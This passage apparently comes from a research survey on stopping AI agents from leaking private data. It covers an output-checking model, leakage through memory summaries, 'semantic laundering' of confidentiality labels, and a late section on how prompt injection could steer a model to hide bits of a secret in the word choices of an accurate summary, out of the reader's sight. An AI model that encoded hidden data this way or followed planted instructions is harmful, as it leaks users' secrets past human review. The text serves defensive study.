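But the checker's instructions are to block any text that reveals, paraphrases, summarises or otherwise derives from a protected record. If it follows them, it will always block the inbox summary that Alice wants to release. FlowSeal's standard is close to noninterference, with a model deciding whether the text meets it. For Omar to get the summary, Alice would have to authorise him to receive the underlying records, and a summary of two records needs authorisation for both. When the records' owner did agree to share them, FlowSeal completed the disclosure in 32.7% of cases, against 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences, mainly because its agent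 asked for consent less often.

The checker's main weakness is paraphrase. It can miss sensitive values that the agent rewords or folds into a longer sentence, and it sometimes blocks harmless text that mentions a record only by name. In the paper's trial on live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage fell from 34.7% to zero, but only sensitive facts that appeared word for word counted as leaks, so the result doesn't rule out leaks through paraphrase.

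Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model. They point out that the checker is isolated from the agent's conversation, but the records it reads may include an unaltered email from a stranger. The checker also sees only one piece of text at a time, so a secret could pass in pieces over several messages, much as two harmless averages revealed the leaver's salary.

### Summaries that stay in memory

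Agents also write summaries to remember users from one conversation to the next. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested how well these summaries protect the information in a chat history. They planted three random strings in each of 500 chat histories, let the agent store the history in one of three forms, and asked it for the strings in several ways. A string counted as leaked only if the agent reproduced it exactly.

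| What the agent stores | Strings recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Strings recovered, GPT-4o-mini | Questions about the user answered correctly, Gemma 3 12B | Questions about the user answered correctly, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | 73% | 70% | 57% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 28% | 52% | 54% |
| One sentence per conversation | 27% | 2% | 50% | 52% |

Storing key facts instead of the user's own words cut leakage by about 60% and reduced useful memory by about five points. When the agent stored the user's own words, letting it look up more past conversations helped both the user and the attacker. With Gemma, correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, and the share of strings the attacker recovered rose from 47% to 90%. When the agent stored summaries, looking up more conversations made almost no difference to leakage on this benchmark.

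The last row of the table shows the problem with Alice's sentence. Under the same English policy, "Store one sentence per conversation", one model kept 27% of the strings and the other kept 2%. The information released depends on the model, which the policy does not specify.

Recovered strings can fall without a similar fall in recovered facts. Chen and colleagues tested separately for facts that survive rewording and facts that depend on an exact string. With Gemma, the agent's recall of rewordable facts went from about 44% to 43%, while recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 32%. A summary often drops a reset code because it is an exact string, but a good summary would keep "She is having treatment for cancer", which can be worded in many ways.

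Summaries can also remain after their sources are deleted. In a smaller test on 50 histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the original messages and then asked the agent for the strings again. In about 20% of cases, it could still supply them from a summary. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, deleting it, and replacing the string with a redaction mark each reduced this to zero. Alice could use any of these fixes on her agent's memory after deleting the hospital letter, but not on the copy in Omar's mailbox.

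### Labels lost in paraphrase

Rewording can also remove the restrictions on a piece of data. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this semantic laundering. If T(t) is the set of restrictions on a text t, and a model turns t into φ(t), laundering occurs when T(φ(t)) is a proper subset of T(t), so that at least one restriction has gone. In their example, a company keeps the name of Project Titan confidential, and three versions of a note pass between agents:

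1. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication"
2. "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project"
3. "Improved login security"

A filter that searches for "Titan" stops the first version and passes the others. Wu and Gong attach restrictions to the source of the data, so the restrictions still apply however the data is reworded. Each message carries a signed token that points to its source. Before an agent sends anything outside the company, software queries the department that owns the source about whether outsiders may receive it and gets back only true or false. On a benchmark of 160 violations and 40 legitimate workflows, the system's F1 score was 0.95 with the tokens and 0.53 without them. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

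Labels that follow the source never drop a restriction in this scheme, but they keep many that no longer matter. The summary "Improved login security" would read the same whatever the project was called, so it reveals nothing about the name. Delimited release would therefore allow it, but Wu and Gong's system would block it. Their published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the system blocked roughly a quarter of the 40 legitimate workflows, although participants in their user study expected it to block under 2% of legitimate operations.

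Wu and Gong define laundering precisely but do not measure it separately, so the drop to 0.53 reflects everything the tokens contribute. They also assume that no attacker controls the agents.

### Readable prose and hidden bits

The best argument for Alice's policy is that she can understand it. She knows what a summary is, but a list of thirty escape hatches would mean nothing to her. She can also read each summary before it goes out. Tests of both SecureClaw and FlowSeal showed that the job often requires prose. Measured leakage also fell, from 94% to 3% of scenarios in one system and by 60% in another.

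However, none of those measurements limits what a model could encode if an injection steered it. If a summary has ten sentences and the model could word each one in four equally natural ways, there are about a million possible versions. The choice among them can carry 20 bits, more than the 13.3 needed for a four-digit PIN. Alice would see only one version, and it would be accurate. As with the approved reply "2 o'clock works", she could not detect the leak by reading it.

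How much this matters depends on who reads the summary. A stranger who plants instructions in Alice's inbox gains nothing from a hidden code that only Omar sees. When Omar is the reader, the more likely harm is that the summary mentions the hospital, which Alice can catch by reading it. If the agent sends the summary to the stranger, the stranger both writes part of the input and reads the output, so the ceiling of 1,560 bits becomes relevant. The same can happen with a summary for Omar if he forwards it or if his own agent answers outside email.

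The falls in leakage also look smaller given what the tests count. Chen and colleagues searched for exact strings, as did Mehta in a test of published chat summaries. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the private items an agent uses internally from those an outsider can recover from its output, and they found that exact matching misses some leakage an attacker could use. FlowSeal's simulated tests are better evidence because a model judged whether paraphrased facts had leaked, but unlike the tests of Clio, they did not include a stranger who planted instructions.

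Ma and Schmid's result on later processing suggests a compromise. Suppose a model reads each of Alice's 40 emails in a separate call, with no access to the others, and files it under one of eight topics. Ordinary code counts the emails in each topic, and a second model that sees only the counts writes Omar a paragraph. There are about 63 million possible sets of counts, so the paragraph can reveal at most 26 bits about the inbox, however long it is and whatever the stranger wrote. An injection in the stranger's email can change only that email's topic.

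The drawback is that Omar learns only that five clients wrote about invoices, not which invoices or what the clients want. The first model may also file an email under the wrong topic. But the declared release is now the eight topic counts, which Alice can read and change. If "medical" is one of the topics, the counts reveal that she has medical mail, but she can remove that topic before the agent sends anything.
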